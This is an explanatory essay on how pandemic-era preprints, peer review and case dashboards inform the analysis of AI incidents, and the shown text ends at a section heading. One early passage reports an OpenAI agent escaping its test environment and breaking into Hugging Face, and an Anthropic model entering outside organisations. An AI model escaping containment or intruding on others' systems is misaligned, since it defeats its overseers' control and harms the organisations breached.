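# Rapid evidence in a crisis: what AI incident analysis can learn from pandemic science

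## Why emergencies need a different kind of evidence

Rapid evidence is research or data published fast enough to inform decisions during an emergency, before the usual scientific checks are complete. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it included papers posted before peer review, public counts of cases and deaths, and drug trials that began within weeks. Much of it proved sound, but some misled doctors and governments. AI incidents, in which an AI system contributes to harm, now raise a similar problem. Companies and regulators have to decide what to do while the facts are incomplete, and the company that built the system often holds most of them.

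The British government faced a decision of this kind in March 2020. It had planned to slow the coronavirus with partial measures. Tests were scarce and officials had no adequate means of tracking infections, so ministers did not know how far the virus had already spread. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times the earlier estimate, and that the plan might overwhelm the hospitals. Advisory restrictions followed on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The lockdown should have come a week earlier, according to the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the independent public inquiry into the country's response. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* gives an estimate that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July if a lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March.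 That estimate comes from a model of events that did not happen. Even so, the government had to decide before a journal could have reviewed the figures of 13 March.

Regulators in 2026 had less evidence and moved more slowly. An AI agent (a program that acts on its own to carry out a task) escaped from a test environment at its developer, OpenAI, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. By the end of that month, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were asking how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments. Other members of the US Congress complained, in a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, that the company had not released the relevant logs. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models within the European Commission, reviewed documents volunteered by OpenAI and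 by a second developer, Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations. It found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Euronews reported this in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies. That was 143 days after Hugging Face's announcement, and any weakness common to such tests could have caused further break-ins in the meantime.

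### Peer review and its pace

Scientists normally use peer review to decide whether a result deserves attention. Researchers send a manuscript to a journal, where an editor rejects it or sends it to reviewers, usually two or three specialists in the same field who had no part in the work. The reviewers report whether the methods can support the conclusions and what is missing. The researchers revise the manuscript, sometimes more than once, and the editor decides whether to publish it. Reviewers mostly judge the text. They seldom receive the raw data and hardly ever repeat the analysis, so they are much better able to catch a weak argument than invented data.

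Peer review can take three to four months at many medical and public health journals, according to *An evaluation of the preprints* (Sterian, Samra and colleagues, 2024), which also compared papers before and after review. It covered 76 papers on mpox, a viral disease that spread internationally in 2022, that researchers had posted as preprints (papers made public before peer review) in the first four months of the outbreak. By July 2024, journals had published 60 of them. Numerical results differed between the two versions in 32 of the 60, but in 22 of those the changes were minor and did not change the main conclusions. For 25 papers, the team could also score the quality of both versions with standard checklists, and most scored low both before and after review.

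Review still has some value. Reviewers cannot add a comparison group to a study that was done without one, but they may have rejected some of the 16 papers still unpublished after two years. Even so, a health official who read the preprints in the summer of 2022 would have learned nearly everything that the journals later printed, weaknesses included.

### The price of waiting and the price of error

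Whether to wait for better evidence depends on the expected harm from waiting and from acting now. Suppose an early study suggests that a restriction would slow an epidemic, and a health agency gives the study a 60% chance of being right. A careful check would settle the matter in two weeks. If the study is right, waiting would lead to 1,000 more deaths. If it is wrong, acting now would impose a useless restriction, whose harm the agency judges equivalent to 300 deaths. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 deaths from waiting and the equivalent of 0.4 × 300 = 120 from acting, so the agency should act despite the 40% chance that the study is wrong.

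In general, let *p* be the chance that the result is right, *W* the loss from waiting if it is right, and *A* the loss from acting if it is wrong. Acting is better when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when *p* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *W*). In the example, the threshold is 300/1,300, or about 23%. For a drug with dangerous side effects that treats a mild illness, *W* might be 100 and *A* 1,000. The threshold then rises to about 91%, and a study with a 60% chance of being right is far too weak to justify acting.

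Emergencies change both losses. If infections double every four days, a two-week delay means that a measure starts with about eleven times as many infected people. *A* shrinks when a decision is easy to reverse. A government can lift a restriction next week, and an AI company can restart a test that it paused, but a patient cannot undo a dose. The calculation also depends on an accurate value of *p*. If a wrong result looks solid, people set *p* too high, and the calculation then leads them to the wrong decision. Most of the practical work on fast evidence therefore aims to make *p* more accurate by giving other people the means to find an error within days.

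### Counting a harm and explaining it

Crises mix two tasks, surveillance and causal investigation. Surveillance is the continuous collection of reports of a harm to track how often it happens and how it spreads or changes. Causal investigation examines why the harm happened and what would have prevented it. Britain's problem in early March 2020 was with surveillance. Scientists knew which virus caused the disease, but ministers did not know how many people had it. In the OpenAI incident, the gaps were mainly in causal investigation. The company published a detailed timeline, but according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the remaining questions are why it restarted its evaluations on 8 July and who authorised that.

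Surveillance needs many brief records in the same form, while an investigator needs one detailed record that includes logs, settings and the decisions of the people in charge. Even a detailed record may not establish the cause. Naming an AI system as the cause means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Their database is a public collection of AI incident records that relies mainly on press reports, legal allegations and other public documents. Its editors often lack basic technical facts, and sometimes nobody has those facts because the logs were too sparse or were destroyed.

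Surveillance and investigation can require different counts of the same events. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, reportedly drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The AI Incident Database groups all 13 events under one entry, *Incident 1547* (2026). The useful number is probably 13 for surveillance but may be two for an investigator, because the company's recall filing gives two different mechanisms, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In six events in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs. In seven around San Francisco, they drove between the cones because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,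 2026) lists whether to count one incident or many among the field's unsettled questions.

Even if everyone agrees on 13, calculating a failure rate requires a denominator, the amount of exposure to divide the count by. If the cars met 50 closed work zones in those weeks, they failed at about one in four; if they met 50,000, they failed at about one in 4,000. The entry doesn't include this figure. Aviation has long had a denominator in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database's explanation of why incident records matter, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would show much less improvement, because people now fly so much more.

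Counts also lag because of reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in a dataset. The database's editors created the construction-zone entry on 19 June, 69 days after the first of the 13 events. Another Waymo taxi strayed onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix on 7 January 2026, and the AI Incident Database added the event as *Incident 1541* (2026) on 18 June, 162 days later. A chart of incidents by event date, made in May, would have made January look slightly safer than it was. Such charts nearly always undercount incidents in the most recent weeks.

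Waiting can fix delays in reporting but not under-reporting, because the missing events are never reported. Britain's case counts in early 2020 left out people who had not been tested, and such counts can rise when testing expands even if the epidemic is not growing. AI incidents can also go unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An incident that monitors miss goes uncounted unless someone notices and reports it.

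### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Researchers need to define AI incidents before they can count them. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition in July 2025. The paper counts near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents. Other definitions require actual harm, and laws on AI use even narrower terms.

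*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the database's editors record public allegations without ruling on them. To decide whether the system played a part, they ask if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. A danger that has not yet produced any event is an "AI issue".

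The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many policymakers use, counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain other legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

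| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Incident | Incident |
| Harm nearly occurred, and an outside factor prevented it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| Harm nearly occurred, and the system's own safeguard prevented it | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A danger exists, but no event has followed from it | Issue | Hazard |

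The taxi on the Phoenix tracks falls in the second row. It reportedly stopped as a train approached, the passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. There were no reports of a collision or an injury. A researcher would count one incident under the database's definition and none under the OECD's, even though the facts are not in dispute. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues expected to bring the database's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues".

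Incident counts do not always follow the published definitions. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses language models to sort them into incidents and hazards, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. When a Waymo taxi narrowly missed a toddler in a San Francisco crosswalk, the monitor labeled the event a "hazard", as the definition requires (OECD, *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco*, 2026). It labeled the construction-zone events an "incident", although they had not led to a collision or an injury either, and its machine-written explanation treats imminent harm as sufficient (OECD, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S*, 2026). The monitor's incident total therefore includes some events that hurt nobody and should not be read as a count of actual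 harms.

These disagreements over wording matter most for near misses, which can teach the same lessons as accidents without anyone being hurt. Older high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

### Five tests for fast evidence

People who use evidence before it has been reviewed need other reasons to trust it. They can apply the same five tests to a death count, a drug trial or a company's account of its own failure.

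In an emergency, evidence must first of all arrive in time to inform the decision. A rough estimate of British infections in the first week of March 2020 would have been more useful than an excellent one at the end of the month, after ministers had acted. People outside the organisation also need to be able to examine the underlying data, such as patient records or system logs, for themselves. A company's timeline of an incident is a summary, and without the logs an outsider can check little more than whether it is consistent.

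The third test is whether the researchers fixed their method in advance. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can drift towards the more striking answer without being dishonest. Ideally, outsiders can verify that the method came first. Sterian and colleagues wrote a protocol before they began their mpox study but made it public only after they had finished, so readers have to trust that the protocol came first.

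Fast work will contain mistakes, so the fourth test is whether corrections are visible. Whoever publishes a figure should mark later changes so that people who relied on the old version can find out. The delays of 69 and 162 days are easy to work out because the database's editors printed the date of each entry beside the date of the event, although their guide makes such notes optional.

Finally, those who report an incident may have an incentive to protect themselves. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an institution can be the best authority on what it did and still protect itself on the question of responsibility. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales if the Commission's probes go ahead. A firm facing such fines may publish only true statements and still have reasons to be selective about what it publishes. Heavier penalties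 for the failure itself strengthen those reasons, unless staying silent would hurt the firm more.

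## Preprints: publishing COVID-19 research before review

Researchers post preprints on websites called preprint servers. Two of them, bioRxiv and medRxiv, carried much of the early medical research on COVID-19. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, launched bioRxiv in 2013 for basic biology, such as genetics and neuroscience. In June 2019, six months before the first known COVID-19 cases, the laboratory, Yale University and the medical publisher BMJ launched medRxiv for clinical and public health research.

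### What screeners check

Before a paper goes online, people briefly check that it is fit to post, without judging whether its findings are right. Sever (2023), a co-founder of both servers, listed the screening questions in slides for a US advisory board: is the submission nonsense, is it science, is it a complete research paper, is it plagiarised, and could it be dangerous? The last question covers subjects on which readers might act, such as vaccine safety, drug doses and the spread of infections. Authors must also declare competing interests, ethics approval, patient consent and the registration of any clinical trial.

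Laboratory heads do most of the screening at bioRxiv and health professionals do most of it at medRxiv, according to *The role of preprints in aiding the speedy dissemination of COVID-19 research* by Editage, a company that sells editing services. *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), by openRxiv, the organisation that now runs both servers, adds that staff make every final decision and sometimes conclude that a paper should wait for peer review. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of 44 servers that accept biomedical papers, which found that only bioRxiv, medRxiv and Research Square check for unfounded medical claims.

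Screening usually takes a day or two. In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) found that medRxiv's submissions grew tenfold in three months in early 2020, yet its screeners took only 0.16 days (about four hours) longer on COVID-19 papers than on others. Screening took about two days longer at medRxiv than at bioRxiv, whatever the paper's subject.

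Both servers also became stricter. From mid-February, bioRxiv rejected papers that proposed COVID-19 treatments based only on computer modelling, and scientists with experience of outbreaks began to look at its coronavirus submissions. The rule surprised a US researcher whose paper bioRxiv rejected in April, according to Caixin Global's *Preprint platforms tighten rules to deter bad coronavirus research* (2020). John Inglis, another co-founder, defended the change, arguing that the servers should ask for more evidence because people were desperate for anything that worked. In January and February, medRxiv's staff considered restricting extreme predictions of how fast the virus would spread, to avoid public panic, but case numbers soon made the idea look naive. Such a rule might have kept back some forecasts that came true.

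### How much research came out this way

By the end of April 2020, researchers had produced more than 19,000 publications on COVID-19, about 35% of them preprints. By the end of October, the total exceeded 125,000 and the preprint share had fallen to about a quarter (30,260 papers across all servers), according to Fraser's team. bioRxiv and medRxiv hosted about 10,000 of these preprints. Researchers had posted only 78 preprints on bioRxiv about Zika during the 2015–2016 epidemic, and 10 about Ebola during the West African epidemic.

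Only 2–7% of journal articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023 had first appeared as preprints, according to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*. Preprints mattered most in the first months, when little other research on the disease was available. Journals sped up too, but the COVID-19 preprints they published by October 2020 still took a median of 68 days to go from posting to publication.

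Publishing weeks before review was sometimes valuable. Watson (2022) describes an early modelling study that appeared on medRxiv weeks before peer review and that governments from Europe to Africa cited in national guidance. Britain's RECOVERY trial also released its finding on the steroid dexamethasone as a preprint. Fraser and colleagues examined 81 policy documents on COVID-19 from the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the British Parliament's science office. Of these, 52 cited preprints, though preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the citations.

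### Comparing preprints with the journal versions

If peer review regularly overturned the findings of preprints, officials who relied on them would have been misled. Several teams have tested whether peer review did this by comparing each preprint with its later journal version.

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) studied the first four months of the pandemic in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*. They took 184 bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints that journals had published by 30 April 2020, some on COVID-19 and the rest on other subjects. Four readers marked every change of meaning in the abstracts and graded how far it altered the conclusions. A main conclusion changed distinctly in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes, which softened, strengthened or slightly altered a conclusion.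 Only one of the 184 journal articles contradicted its preprint.

Not all of these changes came from reviewers. Authors can revise a paper on their own or in response to colleagues, and some post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed and rejected the paper. Outsiders often could not check the results in either version, because access to the underlying data was limited for 38% of the papers.

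*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2022) provides the best evidence for clinical research. Of the 1,399 papers that first appeared on medRxiv in September 2020, journals had published 1,077 (77%) two years later. The team compared 547 preprints with their journal versions, covering clinical trials, observational studies and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). The sample size was identical in 86.4% of the pairs that gave one, and the main numerical results matched exactly in 81.1%. Where the results differed, often because some patients had been added or removed, most still pointed in the same direction with the same statistical significance. The interpretation of the findings was the same in 96.2% of the pairs, and COVID-19 papers did no worse than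 others.

One member of this team co-founded medRxiv and another was an affiliate of the server, as both disclosed. Checking whether numbers match exactly leaves little room for a favourable reading, but deciding whether two interpretations agree takes more judgement, so the 96.2% deserves slightly more caution than the other figures.

In *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, Gehanno's team examined the preprints cited in four influential medical journals. In the first eleven months of 2020, the BMJ, The Lancet, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine published 205 research articles on COVID-19, and 60 of them cited at least one medRxiv preprint. Together they cited 182 preprints, of which 124 were later published in a journal. The data or conclusions changed in 54 of those 124, including 18 whose conclusions changed. In one study of patients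 in New York City, the sample grew from 4,103 people in the preprint to 5,279 in the journal article. The odds ratio for hospital admission, which measures how much being over 75 raised the odds, fell from 66.8 to 37.9. Both versions identified old age as a major risk, but a hospital planner who used the preprint's figure would have greatly overestimated its effect.

| Study | Pairs compared | What counted as a changed conclusion | Share |
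|---|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184, published by April 2020 | A distinct change in a main conclusion of the abstract | 17.2% for COVID-19, 7.2% for other subjects |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies, posted in September 2020 | A different interpretation of the findings or their implications | 3.8% |
| Gehanno and colleagues | 124 preprints cited in four leading journals in 2020 | A different verdict on an effect, or on how uncertain it was | 14.5% |
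| Sterian and colleagues | 60 mpox studies, posted from May to August 2022 | New numbers that reversed a main conclusion | 5% |

The shares differ partly because each team used a different threshold. Timing probably matters too, because in the first months of 2020 authors wrote up small sets of patients that were still growing, and by September they had more data and more experience of the disease.

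### The papers that never reached a journal

All of these comparisons leave out preprints that no journal had published, which made up 322 of the 1,399 in Janda's sample. Brierley's team could compare only a smaller share, because journals had published just 4% of the COVID-19 preprints by the end of April 2020. The COVID-19 papers in the team's sample had taken a median of 19 days to get from the server to the journal, so they were the ones that editors had hurried through.

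The omission could change the answer greatly. If the 3.8% rate of changed interpretations held for all 1,077 published papers in Janda's sample, about 41 would have changed interpretations. If the 322 unpublished papers were all sound, the share with unreliable conclusions would be 41 out of 1,399, or about 3%. It would be about 14% if half of the 322 were unsound, and about 26% if all of them were. The comparisons cannot show which of these shares is closest to the truth.

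A preprint may be sound even if it has no journal version, because some authors never submit their work and null results are hard to publish. But Janda and colleagues suggest that reviewers may mainly stop weak studies and let sound ones through with few changes. If they are right, peer review mostly affects papers that these comparisons exclude. The mpox study provides weak evidence against this. Sterian's team found no clear difference in quality between published and unpublished preprints, but they could score only seven unpublished ones.

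Agreement between a preprint and its published version is also weak evidence that either is correct, because reviewers can approve a false result, as they did with the Surgisphere papers of 2020.

### The HIV-insert preprint

On 31 January 2020, nine researchers in New Delhi posted *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein to HIV-1* (Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues, 2020) on bioRxiv. They reported that the spike, the protein the new coronavirus uses to enter cells, had four short insertions they had not found in other coronaviruses. They wrote that all four resembled parts of proteins from HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and that the resemblance was "unlikely to be fortuitous in nature" (quoted in Undark's *In the Race to Crack Covid-19, Scientists Bypass Peer Review*, 2020).

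Other biologists objected almost at once that the insertions were too short to mean anything. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and one of the insertions was seven amino acids long. There are 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, possible chains of that length. If all were equally common, a database of 50 billion amino acids would contain about 40 exact copies of any one of them by chance. Critics would therefore expect to find the insertion in unrelated organisms if they searched a large database, and those who ran such searches found it there.

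The claim that the insertions were unique was also wrong. In March, researchers at the University of Michigan compared them with a larger collection of coronaviruses and found all four in other viruses. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that three of them occurred in a single bat coronavirus.

The authors withdrew the paper after two days, saying in their notice that they intended to revise it in response to comments on their technical approach and interpretation. As a scientific correction, the withdrawal was far quicker than anything a journal could have managed. Meanwhile, bioRxiv had added a banner to its site warning readers that coronavirus preprints were preliminary and that journalists should not report them as established fact. The screeners had let the paper through because it looked like ordinary research. A database search would have exposed the problem, but screeners do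 not repeat an author's analysis.

The withdrawal had much less effect on the public. ZeroHedge and Infowars, two websites known for misinformation, ran an article based on the paper, and social media users took it as evidence that the virus was man-made, according to Science Feedback's *No, HIV insertions were not identified in the 2019 coronavirus*. The preprint drew 102 news articles and 16,608 tweets, the fourth most tweets of the COVID-19 preprints that Fraser's team studied. The original version stayed online behind the withdrawal notice, and Coda Story reported that Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate in medicine, repeatedly cited it to support a theory that Chinese scientists had made the virus. Keeping a withdrawn paper online lets scientists see what was wrong with it, but also lets others keep citing it.

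### Few comments and few new versions

Most preprints never received this kind of scrutiny. The HIV-insert paper attracted 129 comments on bioRxiv, but only 15.9% of COVID-19 preprints on the two servers received any comments there between January and October 2020, compared with 3.1% of preprints on other subjects. Among the clinical papers in Janda's study, the median was zero comments and the maximum was six. These figures understate the total amount of criticism because critics also wrote on Twitter and elsewhere. Still, a reader who saw no objections beneath a preprint could not infer that anyone had checked it.

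Most preprints on the two servers were never revised, and only 87 of Janda's 547 had more than one version. When a journal published a corrected version, readers of the preprint often had no way of knowing. The medRxiv page did not mention the journal article for 53 of the 124 published preprints that Gehanno's team followed, and the title had changed for 47, which made the article harder to find. Leading medical journals also overlooked published versions. They cited 51 preprints that had already appeared in a journal, and in 21 of those cases the journal version had different data or conclusions.

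### Mpox in 2022

Researchers used preprints again during the 2022 mpox outbreak, after two years of recent practice. The papers were still mostly weak, partly because many researchers surveyed whoever was easiest to reach or did not account for other differences between the groups they compared.

Changed numbers reversed a main conclusion in three of the 60 mpox preprints that reached a journal. In one survey, the preprint reported that 69% of respondents would probably or definitely reduce their number of sexual partners and that 78% would have less sex. The journal version gave 31% and 22%. The preprint and journal figures for each answer add up to 100%, so the authors may have read their answer scale backwards in the preprint. A health agency that trusted the preprint would have expected most people in the group to change their behaviour, when most did not intend to. In another survey,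 the rating of mpox knowledge among people in the Kurdistan region of Iraq changed from "insufficient" to "sufficient" after the authors dropped a question and changed the scoring. In the third paper, syphilis was a risk factor for mpox only in the journal version.

In eight more papers, new numbers strengthened or weakened a conclusion without reversing it. One model predicted 10 to 10,000 additional cases in the preprint, and the journal version lowered the upper figure to 3,000. Seven journal articles also listed conflicts of interest that were missing from the preprints, six of them involving drug or biotechnology companies.

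Sterian and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can use preprints in an emergency if they appraise them as critically as journal articles, which seems right. Their figures do not show whether authors had become more careful since 2020. Brierley's team read only abstracts and Sterian's read whole papers, so their rates of changed conclusions are not comparable.

### A checklist for readers

Critical appraisal takes skill that many readers of preprints lack. Turoman, Heyard and colleagues (2024) designed a checklist called PRECHECK for educated non-specialists, such as students and science journalists, and described it in *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*. They drafted it themselves, asked 26 outside experts to rate each item and revised it after workshops. It has four parts:

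- **Research question:** whether the paper states what it set out to find.
- **Study type:** whether the authors say what kind of study they did, such as a randomised trial or a survey.
- **Transparency and integrity:** whether they mention a study protocol, shared data and materials, ethics approval and conflicts of interest.
- **Limitations:** whether they discuss the weaknesses of the study.

Each part has a quick question that a reader can answer by searching the text, followed by harder ones. A reader who continues to these compares the protocol with what the researchers did and the shared data with the reported results, and checks whether the study had a suitable sample and control group.

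The team tried PRECHECK on three important COVID-19 preprints and three that their authors or servers had retracted. In the final trial, good and bad papers both did well on the quick questions, and only the harder questions clearly separated them. Six papers are too few to establish that the checklist works, especially since members of the team that picked the papers also scored them. PRECHECK also works best for studies of people, so it would have been little help with the HIV-insert preprint, which compared protein sequences. Still, the result is plausible, because any author can add a paragraph on limitations, but it is harder to fake a protocol and a dataset that agree with the paper.

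### Submissions written with AI

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it easier still to produce a paper that looks sound. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Kobak (2026) estimated their use from changes in word frequencies. By the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers in a large archive contained an excess of words that LLMs favour. These were mostly journal articles. Help with wording does not make a finding false, and it benefits researchers who are not native speakers of English. But screeners can now tell very little from good prose about how carefully a study was done.

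Invented references are a more direct sign of carelessness. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, according to a study that The Next Web reported. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the rate was about ten times higher, at one in 277.

The surge in submissions has affected arXiv most. This older server, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, relies on volunteer moderators. In the autumn of 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles, which summarise earlier research, unless they had already passed peer review. Antoniak (2026) found in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that LLM-generated text was more common in review articles than in other papers. But there are so many more of the other papers that almost six times as many of them were LLM-generated, and the restriction did not cover these.

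Later rules applied to all authors. By July 2026, anyone who submitted unchecked LLM output risked a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence must be indisputable, such as a citation of a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. In early October, after submissions had doubled in two years, arXiv began to ration them, Gault (2026) reported. Each person may now submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science becomes public, even though AI tools help honest researchers work faster.

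openRxiv, which manages bioRxiv and medRxiv, has not set a general cap on submissions. In October 2026, it reported more AI-assisted submissions but no flood like those at other servers. Its rules focus on responsibility and require every author to be an identifiable person, to be affiliated with an organisation that can investigate alleged fraud, and to have reviewed any AI-written text. Staff may decline a paper if they find many fabricated references or a discussion written entirely by AI, and authors can appeal. These rules suit an emergency better than a fixed quota does, because a team tracking an epidemic may have more than two results worth posting in a month.

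## Dashboards: counting cases and deaths in public

Most people followed the pandemic day by day through dashboards, which are web pages with regularly updated counts, maps and charts. Peer review was too slow for dashboards, because a case count loses most of its value within a week. Readers had to rely on the people who compiled the numbers, and they needed to know what had been counted.

### Who built them

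Lauren Gardner and a small team at Johns Hopkins University published a map of coronavirus cases on 22 January 2020. By mid-February it had drawn 140 million views, according to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19* (2020). The team began with a single source, the Chinese medical website DXY, and entered every update by hand. Within ten days this had become unmanageable, so the team automated part of the work from 1 February. They also looked for new cases in news reports and on Twitter, and confirmed the numbers with health departments, as *COVID-19 Knowledge Resource Categorization and Tracking* describes.

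By July 2020 the team was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the dashboard every hour. Colleagues at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory wrote code that copied figures from official websites, but people still had to check the sources. Even in March 2022, some health authorities published their numbers in a form software could not read, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*. From February 2020 the team put all its data on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. It also kept running notes on places that counted differently or had changed their method.

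The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not publish a dashboard with cases and tests for each state until May 2020. Two journalists at The Atlantic, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, had already started collecting the states' figures, and a data scientist, Jeff Hammerbacher, was doing the same separately. They merged their efforts as the COVID Tracking Project. Its members recorded tests and patient outcomes in all 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia every day from 7 March 2020 to 7 March 2021. More than 800 volunteers and staff took part, according to UCSF Library's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*, and some were paid through donations. The group built its own tools for data entry and quality checks and made its code public.

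The founders of the COVID Tracking Project expected to be needed for a few weeks. "Every day we hope the CDC will put us out of business," the managing editor, Erin Kissane, said in late March 2020, according to CJR's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone. Can we see clearly now?* They closed the project after a year, when federal data had improved. Madrigal argued in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021) that compiling national statistics had always been the federal government's job. Johns Hopkins continued counting until 10 March 2023. By then many states no longer reported daily, and most people who tested themselves at home never appeared in official counts.

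Our World in Data, a research group based at the University of Oxford, took most of its case and death counts from other compilers, including Johns Hopkins. Its staff assembled an international testing dataset from official sources, and the group published its data for anyone to reuse.

Some dashboards took figures from others. Johns Hopkins took some of its US figures from the COVID Tracking Project, and *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* describes the university's team as an "aggregator of aggregators". The survey also found a national dashboard that credited a long list of sources without specifying which numbers came from which. If two such sites agreed, a reader could not tell whether two teams had confirmed a figure independently or one had copied the other.

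Disagreement between counts could be just as uninformative. *Lessons Learned from CDC's Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance System* reports that the CDC closed its global count for each day at 11:59 p.m. US Eastern Time, while the World Health Organization closed its count at 5 a.m. Two correct totals with the same date could therefore differ by most of a day's cases.

### Correct numbers that misled

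Case counts depended heavily on testing. Suppose a city tests 10,000 people in one week and finds 1,000 cases, then tests 20,000 the next week and finds 1,600. Cases have risen by 60%, but the share of tests that are positive has fallen from 10% to 8%. These figures could fit a growing or a shrinking epidemic, depending on whom the city tested. If it first tested only people with symptoms and then opened the tests to everyone, the positive share would fall even if infections were spreading faster. Dividing cases by tests is useful for tracking the epidemic only if the same kinds of people get tested each week.

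The definition of a Covid-19 death also changed. Public Health England, the agency that compiled the English figures, had been counting the death of anyone who had ever tested positive, even if the test was months earlier. On 12 August 2020 it restricted the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which removed more than 5,000 deaths from the UK total. Any chart that ran through that date without a note combined two measures.

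Deaths also appeared to rise and fall with the working week. Fewer administrators worked in English hospitals at weekends, so hospitals announced fewer deaths on Sundays and Mondays and caught up afterwards. *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method* (Stoner, Halliday and Economou, 2022) reports that in some weeks they announced about twice as many deaths on Wednesday as on Monday. A newspaper that compared each day with the one before could report a surge every week. A seven-day average removes this cycle but reacts more slowly to a real change.

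The most serious confusion was over dates. On 26 March 2020, English hospitals announced 107 deaths, and many readers would have taken this as the previous day's toll. Only 16 of those people had died on 25 March, the statistician Sheila Bird told the Science Media Centre. Later reports showed that at least 179 people had died that day. Deaths of people with confirmed infections in England peaked on 9 April, but reports of them peaked 13 days later, according to *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2022). Charts of deaths by report date, such as those from Johns Hopkins and Our World in Data, would have shown daily deaths rising for almost two weeks after they had begun to fall.

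Sweden's Public Health Agency assigned each death to the day it occurred, which created the opposite problem, because the counts for the most recent days were always too low. The agency knew this and ended its trend line ten days before each press conference, but that wasn't early enough. On 8 May 2020 it showed 69 deaths for 28 April, a figure that eventually rose to 83. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2023) reports that at the height of the first wave, officials believed deaths had levelled off at around 60 a day when the true number was close to 120.

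Deaths are better charted by date of death than by date of report if recent counts can be corrected for deaths not yet reported. A chart by date of report shows turning points late, whereas date of death keeps the information about when people died. Without the correction, though, a chart by date of death can show a recent improvement that may not exist.

### The lost English cases

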